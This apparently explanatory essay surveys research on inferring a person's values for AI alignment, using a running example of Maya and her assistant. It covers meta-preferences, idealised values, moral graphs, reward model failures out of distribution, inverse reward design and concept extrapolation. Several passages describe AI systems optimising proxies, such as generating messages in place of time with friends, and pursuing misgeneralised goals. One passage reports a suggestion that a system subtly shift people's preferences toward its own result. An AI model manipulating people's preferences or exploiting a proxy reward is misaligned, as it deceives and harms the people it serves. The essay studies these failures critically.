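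A higher-level preference doesn't automatically have more authority than a lower-level one. Armstrong says that a vague wish to meet some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. Philosophers may want their higher-level preferences to count for more, but that is just another preference to include, and other people may not share it. The natural place to stop is therefore with the preferences Maya already holds when the assistant asks, provided the assistant doesn't prompt her to form more.

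Stopping at the wrong level matters less than the last column suggests, because the gap between the two weights halves at every level (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on) and approaches a tie. The ranking also stops changing if the starting weights are different. If scrolling starts at 2.5, sleep ranks higher as soon as the assistant counts any meta-preference, and if scrolling starts at 3.5, it ranks higher from the preference about guilt onwards.

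When the winner keeps changing, the assistant has good reason to look for a third option. Suppose an hour with the feed after dinner gives Maya 80% of what she gets from it at midnight and doesn't reduce her sleep. Using the weights in the first row, that option scores 0.8 × 3 + 2 = 4.4, against 3 for scrolling at midnight and 2 for sleep alone. It also wins in every other row, so the assistant can suggest it without knowing where to stop.

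### Self-reference, refusal and cruelty

Working down from the top requires every meta-preference to apply only to preferences below it. Some preferences apply to themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is a simple preference, so a rule that favours simple preferences would also favour this one. If it has strength s and boosts itself along with the rest, its final strength x must satisfy

$$x = s(1 + x), \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{s}{1 - s}$$

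At s = 0.5 the final strength is 1, but at s = 0.9 it is 9, so a fairly strong preference for simplicity dominates everything else. "I want my values to be complex" is also a simple preference, so it would undermine itself. Armstrong's procedure excludes such loops. He thinks tools from logic can probably solve outright paradoxes.

Armstrong worries more about people who reject any values that a machine works out for them. If an AI system tells people "this is what you really want", many will say no because they object to having the answer imposed on them, so improving the answer won't help. He suggests involving the person in constructing it. He also suggests that designers who were confident that the result was safe might want the system to subtly shift the person's preferences towards it. A commenter replied that people who discovered this would trust the system less and rebel more. Another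 problem is that if a system has to change people to get their agreement, that agreement is no longer evidence that the system inferred their values correctly.

The procedure can produce a cruel utility function even when it works as intended. Someone who hates a neighbour for a theft the neighbour didn't commit will lose that preference when the system corrects the belief. But someone who enjoys other people's suffering, and is content to be like that, will keep the preference. Armstrong accepts this because he aims to describe one person's preferences, not improve them. He suggests removing preferences for harming others later, when combining many people's utility functions. This is sensible, but the standard for removing them comes from outside the cruel person's own values.

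### Objections to the procedure

A commenter raised a strong objection to the step from partial preferences to full ones. The commenter valued the existence of positive conscious experiences but couldn't tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Extending that preference to every possible world would require solving a hard philosophical problem, and the commenter couldn't see how standard machine learning could do it. People seem to extend such concepts by doing philosophy, so an AI system might have to learn to do philosophy first. Armstrong replied that the problem belongs to an earlier stage, where the system works out what people's concepts refer to, and he agreed that machine learning couldn't yet solve it. Moving the problem to an earlier stage doesn't make it any easier, and it arises even in Maya's case, where someone has to decide whether an evening spent talking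 to an AI companion counts as time to herself.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects to the use of meta-preferences because people often make claims about how to reason about their values that would be disastrous if a system acted on them. If one doesn't already trust the system, each extra level of such reasoning is a reason to trust it less. The procedure also asks people many separate questions without building a model of the person that could keep the answers consistent. When a commenter elsewhere worried that many people have terrible meta-preferences, Armstrong said that in those cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That may be the right choice, but someone has to decide which meta-preferences are terrible.

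The same essay compares the agenda to early work on image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features by hand before larger models with more computing power did better without them. Language models have since made this comparison more convincing, because a current model can sort Maya's remarks into wants and wants about wants without a specially designed component. It still can't find the correct weights in her remarks if she has never settled how much each want matters.

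Armstrong argues that even a poor approximation of the ideal result would avoid disasters. Suppose an AI system considers ending all meaningful human contact because contact sometimes causes pain. People can easily see that this would be terrible, so a very intelligent system should see it too. A commenter pointed out that a system's intelligence is no evidence in favour of a procedure that people designed separately from it. Armstrong clarified that the procedure would define what the person wants, and the system would have to approximate it. The argument therefore addresses the risk that a system misunderstands the definition, but not the risk that the definition is wrong. Armstrong put the chance of reaching safe AI this way at 10% or a little more, though he was 95% confident that some of the ideas would help other approaches.

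### What a better-informed person would want

Armstrong starts from what people want now, whereas an older approach in philosophy asks what they would want if they knew more. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the basic case for the older approach. A thirsty person who learns that a glass contains poison no longer wants to drink from it, and the new desire seems better because it is better informed. *Full-information theories* extend this to everything a person could learn. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article that criticises these theories, summarises them as the view that what is good for someone is roughly what they would want for themselves if they fully understood their situation and the different ways their life could go.

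A person who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person would already know and have no wish to look it up. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes how philosophers such as Peter Railton therefore ask what the ideal version would want the actual person to want, rather than what it would want for itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI safety researchers, proposed a related goal for AI systems in 2004, called *coherent extrapolated volition*. It is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes then agree. In a comment beneath the essay on ideal advisors, Yudkowsky explains how this might work for one person. The AI system builds a model that predicts the person's decisions and separates their values from their beliefs. It then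 replaces their beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again. If the person was about to drink bleach, thinking it was water, the model would now predict that they choose the water.

This works well if Maya is wrong about when her shift starts. It gets harder when she doesn't know what another way of living would be like. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave them unable to judge another fairly. Suppose one Maya spends ten years going to bed early and then ten years with a solitary hour every night, while another Maya does the same in reverse order. Both would know what each life is like, but they might well disagree about which is better.

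Sobel considered having the person's idealised self live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. He objected that suddenly remembering a life from a new point of view may be very unlike having lived it, and that the process might drive the person mad. He also noted that a person's idealised selves at different times may give conflicting advice.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI system simulates many versions of the person, starting from different times and developing along different paths, and they vote and trade with one another. They can reach a decision despite their conflicts, without any of them having to forget anything. But the result depends on which versions are included. If most possible paths lead to madness, most members of a randomly chosen parliament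 will be mad. One commenter asked why a vote should settle conflicts within a person when few people accept it as the final answer to conflicts between people.

Yudkowsky questions whether living a life makes someone the best judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that opinion to count as a reason to give it to him. He would rather judge those future experiences by his current values. This avoids deferring to the addict, but it returns authority to the present person, whose values are the ones in conflict.

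The ideal version may also be too different from the actual person. Sobel worried that someone who had experienced near-perfection might see an ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. Yudkowsky replied that this conclusion comes from judging gains and losses relative to one's own position, a habit the system would have to correct anyway to get consistent values.

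A more general version of the worry is harder to answer. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that the judgements of a fully informed self, with a "birds-eye point of view" over all the lives a person could lead, would lack authority over the actual person. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related point that the limits the theory removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Maya may treasure the hour after midnight because it is the only one nobody else has a claim on. A version of her with unlimited time and no fatigue might know this and still not care about the hour as she does.

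Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information theories against part of this criticism. Rosati had argued that these theories tie people too closely to their current motives, when people also have ideals about who to become. Beaulieu replies that those ideals are among a person's motives, so a theory can include them. If Maya wants to become someone who sleeps well, the idealisation can include that. But this doesn't help her if she has two ideals that lead to different futures. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, concludes that people can't always aim to match the self they would become in ideal conditions, and sometimes have to create themselves.

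A little idealisation is much easier to defend than a lot. When an assistant corrects one false belief, Maya can hear the correction and see whether she changes her mind. After thousands of simulated years of reflection, only the simulated people could confirm the result. Armstrong is also somewhat suspicious of such long reflection, because people may simply drift. His procedure would count an idealised self's conclusions only to the extent that the actual person wants to be guided by them.

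### Standards for the assistant's role

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these ways of cleaning up preferences rely on values from outside those preferences. Someone has to decide how much information is enough, or which conditions distort a choice, and a list of preferences can't settle these questions.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI system should aim to meet the standards appropriate to its role rather than to satisfy people's preferences, though they accept that preferences are useful evidence about what people value. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would.

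Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When raters compare two chatbot answers, they usually judge which is more helpful, honest or harmless, rather than which they would personally like to receive. The reward model therefore learns to approximate those standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single reward score is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost, but they don't expect it to work for an assistant that helps with someone's whole life.

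Their good assistant admits uncertainty about what the person wants and doesn't assume that a preference in one setting applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It puts their values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, lets those values change but doesn't manipulate them, and refuses to harm others. Such an assistant wouldn't need to calculate whether scrolling is worth 2.25 or 1.875 to Maya. It could tell her that she seems torn, suggest an hour with the feed after dinner, and let her decide.

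This also gives the assistant a reason, based on its role, to refuse to help the cruel user with cruelty, so it doesn't have to pretend that the user secretly wants to be kind.

The assistant still has to infer values under this proposal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that it must learn each user's preferences, separately from learning how to assist. Because the standard lets values outrank requests, the assistant must also tell the two apart. If Maya asks for the feed at midnight, the assistant has to judge whether this is a passing request or reflects how much she values her time alone.

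Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, because people who rank outcomes differently may still agree on how an assistant should behave. That seems right for many questions. For example, people who disagree about late nights can agree that an assistant shouldn't secretly work for the company that runs the feed. Where no real agreement exists, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms that people would agree on in a hypothetical negotiation. This brings back a version of the problem with idealisation, because the result depends on how one imagines the negotiation.

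*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes preference optimisation as a dominant approach for language models, but objects that it fixes the target when developers collect the data, while users and the world keep changing. The written principles that developers now use are closer to standards for a role, but Edelman and colleagues consider plain text too loose. If a model is instructed to be helpful and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, it could supply them, refuse, or explain the concepts, and each could count as helpful. They want representations of values that include the reasons behind them and how they fit together, but acknowledge that these are still mostly theoretical.

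### Moral graphs

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built and tested one such representation. They define values as criteria people use when choosing that matter to them for more than practical reasons. For example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend needs it to be open and wants it to be intimate. Only intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects what they care about in the friendship.

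Their method has three stages:

1. A chatbot interviews each person about how an AI system should respond to a difficult request. If the person offers a slogan, the chatbot asks what they paid attention to in similar choices of their own. It then writes a *values card* that lists those things, and the person can edit it.
2. A language model writes short stories about someone who moves from living by one card to living by another. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
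3. If most of them say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second. The cards and arrows together form a *moral graph*.

To find the leading values, they use PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A card scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring cards. If people think A is wiser than B, and D is wiser than A, the support for A also counts towards D.

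The researchers tried this with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% completed a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed only one small loop.

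Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented. After seeing one value that others judged wiser than their own and one that others judged less wise, 89% thought their own had ended up in a fair place. These answers are good evidence that people would accept the method, which matters if the standards for AI systems are to be negotiated, but weaker evidence that the values ranked highest are wiser.

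The researchers also looked for signs that the method picks up expertise. In 60 interviews about abortion, participants mentioned having had or considered one, and the value they expressed most often was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. That is consistent with the method picking up expertise, but the evidence covers only one value in one scenario.

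Another test checked whether the values apply beyond the request that produced them. Participants were as likely to choose cards written for other requests (38.3%) as cards written for their own (38.2%). But the software had preselected cards that resembled each participant's own value, which would tend to make the two rates similar.

The stories are the weakest part of the method. Klingefjord and colleagues designed them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A better test would show a second group the same change in reverse. If both groups usually said the person had become wiser, the arrows would reflect how the stories were told. The researchers also hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, so the study doesn't show how an AI system using it would behave.

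For conflicts like Maya's, it is most useful to find a value that explains what two others have in common and when each should take priority. If the assistant asks about her late nights, she might arrive at a card about having an hour to herself. That value could explain both why she scrolls and why she resents the guilt, and it would let her see that the hour doesn't have to be at midnight. But if the assistant tells her a story about someone who grows wiser by putting the phone away, it should also tell her one about someone who grows wiser by keeping the phone and dropping the guilt.

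## Using inferred values in situations unlike the training data

Suppose Maya and her assistant have settled on a reward function that fits every evening in her history, and she agrees with it when she reads it. A capable assistant will soon give her options that are not in that history. The reward function can rank these new options wrongly even if her own judgement doesn't change, because it has only been tested on past evenings.

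### Features that move together

Maya likes seeing her friends. In her phone's records, 10 messages go with every hour she spends with them, because they use messages to arrange where to meet and to share photographs afterwards. A system that learns from these evenings could conclude that she values the hours, h, or that she values the messages, m. If it divides the messages by 10, both explanations give every evening the same score, and so does any mixture of them:

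$$R(h, m) = w\,h + (1 - w)\,\frac{m}{10}$$

When m = 10h, this equals h for every value of w, so a million more such evenings wouldn't help to find w. Real records would include a few evenings when m isn't 10h, but the estimate of w would depend entirely on those.

Now the assistant can arrange two new kinds of evening. Maya could spend 5 hours at a friend's house with the phones in a drawer, which takes only 10 messages. Or she could stay at home, see no one, and exchange 200 messages in group chats that the assistant keeps lively.

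| Evening | Score if hours matter | Score if messages matter | Equal blend | Worse of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours, 10 messages | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 hours, 200 messages | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

An assistant that blends the two hypotheses equally picks the evening at home, while one that keeps both and judges each evening by its worse score picks the friend's house.

Uncertainty alone is therefore no protection. An assistant that gives each hypothesis a 50% probability and maximises the expected score is using the equal blend. To choose the friend's house, it would need to be more than 79% sure that Maya values the hours. If it could generate 2,000 messages in an evening, it would need to be about 98% sure.

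The required certainty rises because optimisation favours cases where the features separate. While hours and messages rise together, the assistant can raise the score only by providing more of both. Once it can provide one without the other, it gets the highest score from whichever is easier to provide, and messages take almost no effort. An assistant that picked new evenings at random would sometimes pick one with many messages and no friends, but one that searches for the highest score will find such an evening nearly every time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same effect in language models: the more strongly developers optimise a model against a reward model, the more its responses may differ from the ones that raters labelled.

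### Low training error and high regret

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its average error on data similar to its training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a low enough error guarantees low regret, meaning that the resulting policy performs nearly as well as the best one. But they also prove that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic training distributions under which a reward model with that error can produce a policy with high regret.

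Some arithmetic shows how both can be true. If the average error is ε and one kind of evening makes up a fraction d of the data, the error on that kind of evening can be as large as ε/d. Suppose the average error is 0.01, and one evening in a thousand has many messages and no friends. The error on those evenings can be as large as 10, enough to rank them above 5 hours with friends. To guarantee an error below 1 on those evenings, the developers would have to bring the average error below 0.001. If such evenings never occur in the data, no average error is low enough. A language model can produce so many different responses that nearly all of them are missing from the data.

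The usual precaution is to penalise the model during training for moving away from its original behaviour, but Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain. The penalty discourages unfamiliar responses, but a large enough mistaken score can outweigh it. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends tracking how far the model has moved and inspecting the examples with the most extreme rewards. It also warns that a reward model can predict preferences accurately on average but fail systematically for one group of prompts or for a minority of raters.

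### How reward models perform outside their training data

RewardBench, a popular test, has a flaw that closely parallels Maya's messages. The test measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. In its mathematics questions, the correct response always puts the final answer in a box and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading, so a reward model could do well by recognising either correct mathematics or boxes. When Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats in *reWordBench* and left the mathematics unchanged, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%.

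Researchers trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text. On a set of difficult chat questions, altering the text in various ways lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 16.6 percentage points, and the new model's by only 8.7. But the new model was less accurate on the original questions (66.4% against 70.6%), so it was only 3.6 points better on the altered ones.

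Changes to the responses seem to reduce a reward model's accuracy more than changes to the prompts. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), accuracy was 72.3% on familiar data, 70.29% when the prompts were translated into other languages, and 65.69% when some words in the responses were replaced with random ones. This is a problem because training a language model against a reward model changes its responses. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *RewardBench 2* that even a reward model with a high score on their benchmark can work much worse in training if it comes from a different family of language models than the one it is training.

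RewardBench 2 consists mostly of human prompts that no earlier test had used, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from the format rather than the unfamiliar prompts. Models had to pick the best of four responses instead of two, so random guessing would score 25% instead of 50%.

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on both ranking pairs of responses and picking the right response out of four, which gives a sense of how much the format matters. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles and a request to suit each one. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants precise legal wording, and a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. The model that did best on pairs ranked 69.97% of them correctly, but picked the right response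 out of four only 49.16% of the time. No model scored above 49.27% on picking from four. The researchers checked only a fifth of the tasks by hand, so a few of the "right" answers may be debatable. Still, these reward models have plausibly learned what people generally like in an answer, which usually matches what a particular person asked for but does not here.

Unfamiliar data don't always lower accuracy. In *SoliReward* (2025), a reward model for generated videos was 78.48% accurate at assessing physical realism and deformed shapes on familiar data and 80.08% accurate on unfamiliar data. The unfamiliar set may have been easier.

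A reward model can also apply a learned preference too broadly. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that reward models which had learned to prefer harmful responses from just 1,000 pairs also preferred them on open-ended general questions unlike the training pairs. Language models trained on the same pairs showed nothing close to this effect. So a reward model's scores outside its training data can be consistently wrong in one direction, rather than always being random noise that optimisation would exploit in scattered ways.

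### A stated reward as evidence about familiar cases

One remedy is to treat a reward function as evidence of what its designer wants only in the situations they had in mind, rather than as the definition of what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes this approach. Its example is a robot that has to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so the reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward function literally will drive straight through it.

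*Inverse reward design* instead asks what the designer might have wanted, given that they wrote this reward function for that place. Let φ(ξ) list the features of a path ξ, such as how much grass it crosses. The designer writes weights w̃ for these features, which may differ from the weights w\* that express what they really want. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\; \mathbb{E}[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\xi) \mid \tilde{w}, \text{training environment}\,]\bigr)$$

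In words, designers tend to write reward functions that would make the robot do well in the training environment by their true standards. A higher β means they are better at this. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate w\*.

The training environment contains no lava, so the expected reward there is the same whether the designer hates lava, likes it or doesn't care. All three possibilities therefore keep their prior probabilities, and the robot can tell that it doesn't know the value of lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then have the robot plan for the worst case by sampling many candidate weights and choosing the path with the highest minimum score under those weights. In their tests, this robot went around the lava.

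Another of their tests resembles Maya's messages. The robot has two sensors that always agree during training, and the designer's reward relies on one of them. On the new map, one sensor registers some cells as the target while the other registers them as grass. The literal robot may head for those cells, while the cautious one goes to a target that both sensors detect.

A harder version had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements for each cell. The cautious robot still largely avoided the lava when the designer's reward applied to the raw measurements. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to find weights on the raw measurements that matched behaviour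 planned from the classifier's labels and estimate how uncertain those weights were.

Suppose Maya tells her assistant "no screens after midnight". When she made the rule, her feed was the only thing keeping her up, so "nothing that keeps me awake" would have had the same effect. Once the assistant can read the news aloud in the dark, it should treat her original rule as evidence for both versions. She doesn't have to word her rules perfectly for this to work. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the candidates for what someone really wants can be richer than the rules they can write down.

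She could also make separate rules for weeknights, holidays and evenings when friends visit. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines reward functions that a designer wrote separately for several environments and treats each as evidence about the same underlying goal. This narrows the possible goals, but only for environments that somebody thought of.

### What worst-case planning costs

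The result of worst-case planning depends on each hypothesis's zero point, a technical weakness that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss in detail. Suppose we subtract 10 from every score under the hypothesis that Maya values messages. Her choices can't rule out the new scores, because the subtraction doesn't change which evening is better under that hypothesis. But the scores for the evening at the friend's house are now 5 and −9, and those for the evening at home are 0 and 10. The worst scores are −9 and 0, so the assistant keeps her at home.

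The scores therefore need a common reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three, and the average behaviour in the training environment worked best, probably because their training and test maps were similar. If Maya's usual evening has 2 hours with friends and 20 messages, we can subtract 2 from every score. The worst scores become −1 for the friend's house and −2 for staying at home, and the assistant makes the right choice again.

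However, the usual evening scores 0 under both hypotheses, so it beats both new evenings. If it is available, the assistant will choose its 2 hours with friends over 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their robot, which would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava.

They name two more limitations. As with other Bayesian methods, the prior has to include something close to the true reward function. If Maya values the company of people who know her well, but the assistant considers only hours and messages as things she might value, planning for the worse of the two won't protect her from 5 hours in a room full of strangers. The model of the designer is also simple and doesn't cover systematic errors, such as always forgetting the same kind of thing.

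### Concepts whose usual companions separate

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer has a view about lava, even if they forgot to express it. Sometimes the person has no view, because their concept never had to cover the new case. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) give the example of death in *Concept Extrapolation*. For most of history, a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain occurred together, so people could define death by the heart. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it, so a police robot with the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing their patients.

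Franklin and colleagues call it *model splintering* when the features behind a concept no longer occur together and the old definition stops working. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

Suppose Maya asks her assistant to buy only natural food. All the natural food she has bought so far came from a farm, had few additives and was something her grandparents would have recognised. Then a shop starts selling chicken grown from cells in a tank. It has no additives and tastes like ordinary chicken, but it didn't come from a farm. The assistant has to decide whether it counts as natural.

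*Reward splintering for AI design* suggests first asking why the concept matters to the person. The new chicken counts as natural if Maya wanted to avoid additives, but not if she wanted to support farmers. If her reasons don't settle the question, her meta-preferences might. For example, she might want to treat similar cases alike and already count factory-made yoghurt as natural. If her meta-preferences also conflict depending on how the question is worded, the essay recommends accepting that the concept can be extended in several ways and acting on a cautious mixture of them.

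People who write dictionaries face the same question about "natural", but their answer matters less. In the essay's example, someone could decide that people who can't form new memories don't have "true happiness". This might be a harmless refinement if the term is only used for description. But if an AI system's goal is to increase true happiness, it would then be free to sacrifice those people's happiness for anything else it values.

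### Finding the right candidates

Before a system can choose between extensions of a concept, it has to generate them. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong calls this one of the bigger challenges. He illustrates it with images of one digit above another. If every training image has two zeros or two ones, people notice two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But a system could also classify the images by any curve of either digit, so there are hundreds of possible features. Once it has images with a zero above a one, it can detect which features separate, even if those images are unlabeled. Similarly, records of evenings when Maya's friends visited without any messages would show that hours and messages can separate, even if nobody recorded how much she enjoyed those evenings.

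*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in a video game. An agent starts at the left of each level and gets a reward for reaching a coin, which in training is always at the far right. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had shown this in the same game. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent often avoids the obstacles, passes the coin and runs to the end of the level.

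Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any rewards. From these, a proprietary algorithm produced two hypotheses about the goal, reaching the right-hand side and getting the coin. They then tested four agents on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
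| Maximises the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Pursues the hypothesis that a person chose | 71.70% |

The person only had to choose between two pictures, one for each hypothesis. That choice added about 6 points, roughly as much as having the two hypotheses did. But the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the test covered only one game with one hidden ambiguity.

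Averaging helped in CoinRun, although it picked the wrong evening for Maya. Each hypothesis in CoinRun gives a reward of at most 1, and an agent can often get the coin on its way to the wall. The reward from Maya's messages has no such limit, so enough messages can outweigh any loss of time with her friends.

More varied training can remove the ambiguity without any hypotheses. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to get coins placed anywhere. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same principle to people by choosing the environments in which to observe them. A weekend with friends somewhere without phone reception would separate the hours Maya spends with them from the messages. Developers still have to know what to vary, which was easy in CoinRun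 because the experimenters had built in the ambiguity themselves.

### Mixing candidates cautiously

Armstrong suggests that people's values usually have diminishing returns, so a system could add up the logarithms of the scores instead of the scores themselves. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so Maya's assistant would never choose an evening with 0 hours with friends, whatever else it offered. Adding 1 to every score avoids this, but then the evening at home wins again, by 3.04 to 2.48. Designers have to choose the formula as carefully as the zero point in worst-case planning.

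The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raises a deeper objection. Suppose one hypothesis is that he always wants a high bank balance, and another is that he wants a high one until a certain date and a low one afterwards. Both fit all his behaviour before that date. After it they are opposites, so nothing counts as good under both, and averaging them gives zero for everything. Armstrong replies that human values rarely reverse for no reason, and that people would reject such a reversal if asked, so a system should give it very little weight. He also describes the cautious mixture as a placeholder. His reply is convincing for bank balances, but it requires whoever builds the system to supply a normative assumption about which changes count as having a reason.

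### Noticing unfamiliar cases

All these remedies need some way to recognise that a situation is new in a way that matters. *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes measuring how much the candidate reward functions disagree about what to do:

$$S = \sum_r f(r)\, m(r) \;-\; m\Bigl(\sum_r f(r)\, r\Bigr)$$

Here f(r) is the weight of candidate r, which is higher the simpler r is and the better it fits the data, and m(r) is the best score a system could achieve by pursuing r alone. The formula compares pursuing each candidate separately with pursuing a single blend of them.

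On Maya's old evenings, the hours and messages hypotheses agree on the best choice, so S = 0. With the two new evenings, the best possible scores are 5 and 20. Weighted equally, they average 12.5, while the best score for the blend is 10, so S = 2.5. The assistant can then be more careful, either by asking Maya or by falling back on something safe, depending on the downsides of each. Like worst-case planning, this measure can't detect a disagreement with a hypothesis that isn't on the list.

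Other detectors look for inputs that differ from the training data, without considering any reward functions. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes a test of several in CoinRun, where the agent could hand control to a mentor and was meant to do so only when needed. Two established kinds of detector did no better than asking for help at random. Asking when the agent's most probable action had a low probability did better. So did an even simpler rule that asked with a fixed probability at every step, so that an agent stuck for a long time would eventually get help. Plaut points out that this rule works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. Help would come too late for an agent whose mistaken goal was dangerous.

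Plaut suspects that the detectors failed because moving a small coin is a much subtler change than those they usually have to find. The agent has seen coins, walls and empty ground many times, and only their arrangement is new. Similarly, Maya has often spent 5 hours with friends and has often exchanged 10 messages in an evening. A detector that checked each number separately would not flag an evening when she did both.

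### Missing data or an undefined value

Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and now finds a vase there. Its training data are equally compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. The owner almost certainly has a view, so the robot could find out by asking one question. But Maya may have no view about whether chicken grown in a tank is natural, in which case no amount of data about her would contain the answer.

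| Method | Can it tell that data are missing? | Can it tell that a value is undefined? |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Yes, if the right candidates are on its list | No, it assumes that one candidate is true |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Sometimes, but not what is missing | No |
| Measuring disagreement between candidates | Yes, if they favour different actions | No, the measure is the same either way |
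| Concept extrapolation with questions | Yes, if the person's answers settle the matter | Partly, if the answers keep depending on how it asks |

The last row offers the only practical test. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes a system that can choose between two questions and predicts that the answers would lead to very different reward functions. The essay treats this mainly as a danger, since the system could pick whichever question leads to the goal it prefers. Such a difference also suggests that the person doesn't yet have an answer. Suppose Maya calls the chicken natural when the assistant mentions additives, and unnatural when it mentions the tank. If she still does so once she knows all the facts, a third question won't uncover her real opinion. The test isn't conclusive, because tiredness or confusion can also make people's answers inconsistent.

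An AI system doesn't always need to settle a value that a person has left undefined. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of how many human lives the Mona Lisa is worth, which he considers undefined for anyone who hasn't worked it out. People who did work it out would reach many different answers, but hardly any would lead to a world without art or a world without people. An AI system that avoids both outcomes can leave the number undecided. Maya's assistant can likewise leave the question about chicken undecided by buying the kind from a farm, as long as the shop still sells it.

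## When the person's own judgement changes or breaks down

An assistant can often ask Maya about an unfamiliar case, but this works only if she can judge the case herself. Her judgement formed in particular circumstances, and a capable assistant could take her far outside them or change what she wants.

### Human values outside familiar conditions

The AI safety researcher Wei Dai argues that human values may share a weakness with machine-learning systems. An image classifier can be accurate on ordinary photographs but fail on unusual ones, or on *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has found by searching for errors. People also learned their values from a limited range of experience. Dai suspects that their value judgements are sensible only within a small range of possible situations and close to random outside it.

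An AI system that means well could still push people out of that region. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, or offer them entertainment that part of their motivation can't resist. If someone asks it for moral arguments, it might produce one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Even sincerely trying to find out what people like most carries this risk, because searching for the experience with the highest rating is also a good way to find adversarial examples. If Maya's assistant generates thousands of videos and keeps the ones she rates highest, those may be videos she can't stop watching rather than videos she loves.

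Deliberate manipulation is a harder problem because a manipulator can easily check whether the target now believes or does the intended thing. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Maya could block all outside messages, but she would stop learning from other people. Dai points out that this favours people with simple, fixed values, who don't think they have anything left to learn.

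One researcher replied that quick intuitions probably fail in strange environments, but that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in. Adversarial examples for image classifiers, by contrast, are often very close to the training data. Dai agreed that reasoning may reach correct judgements given enough time and friendly company, but said that it can be wrong for long periods and that perhaps only a minority of people would reach them.

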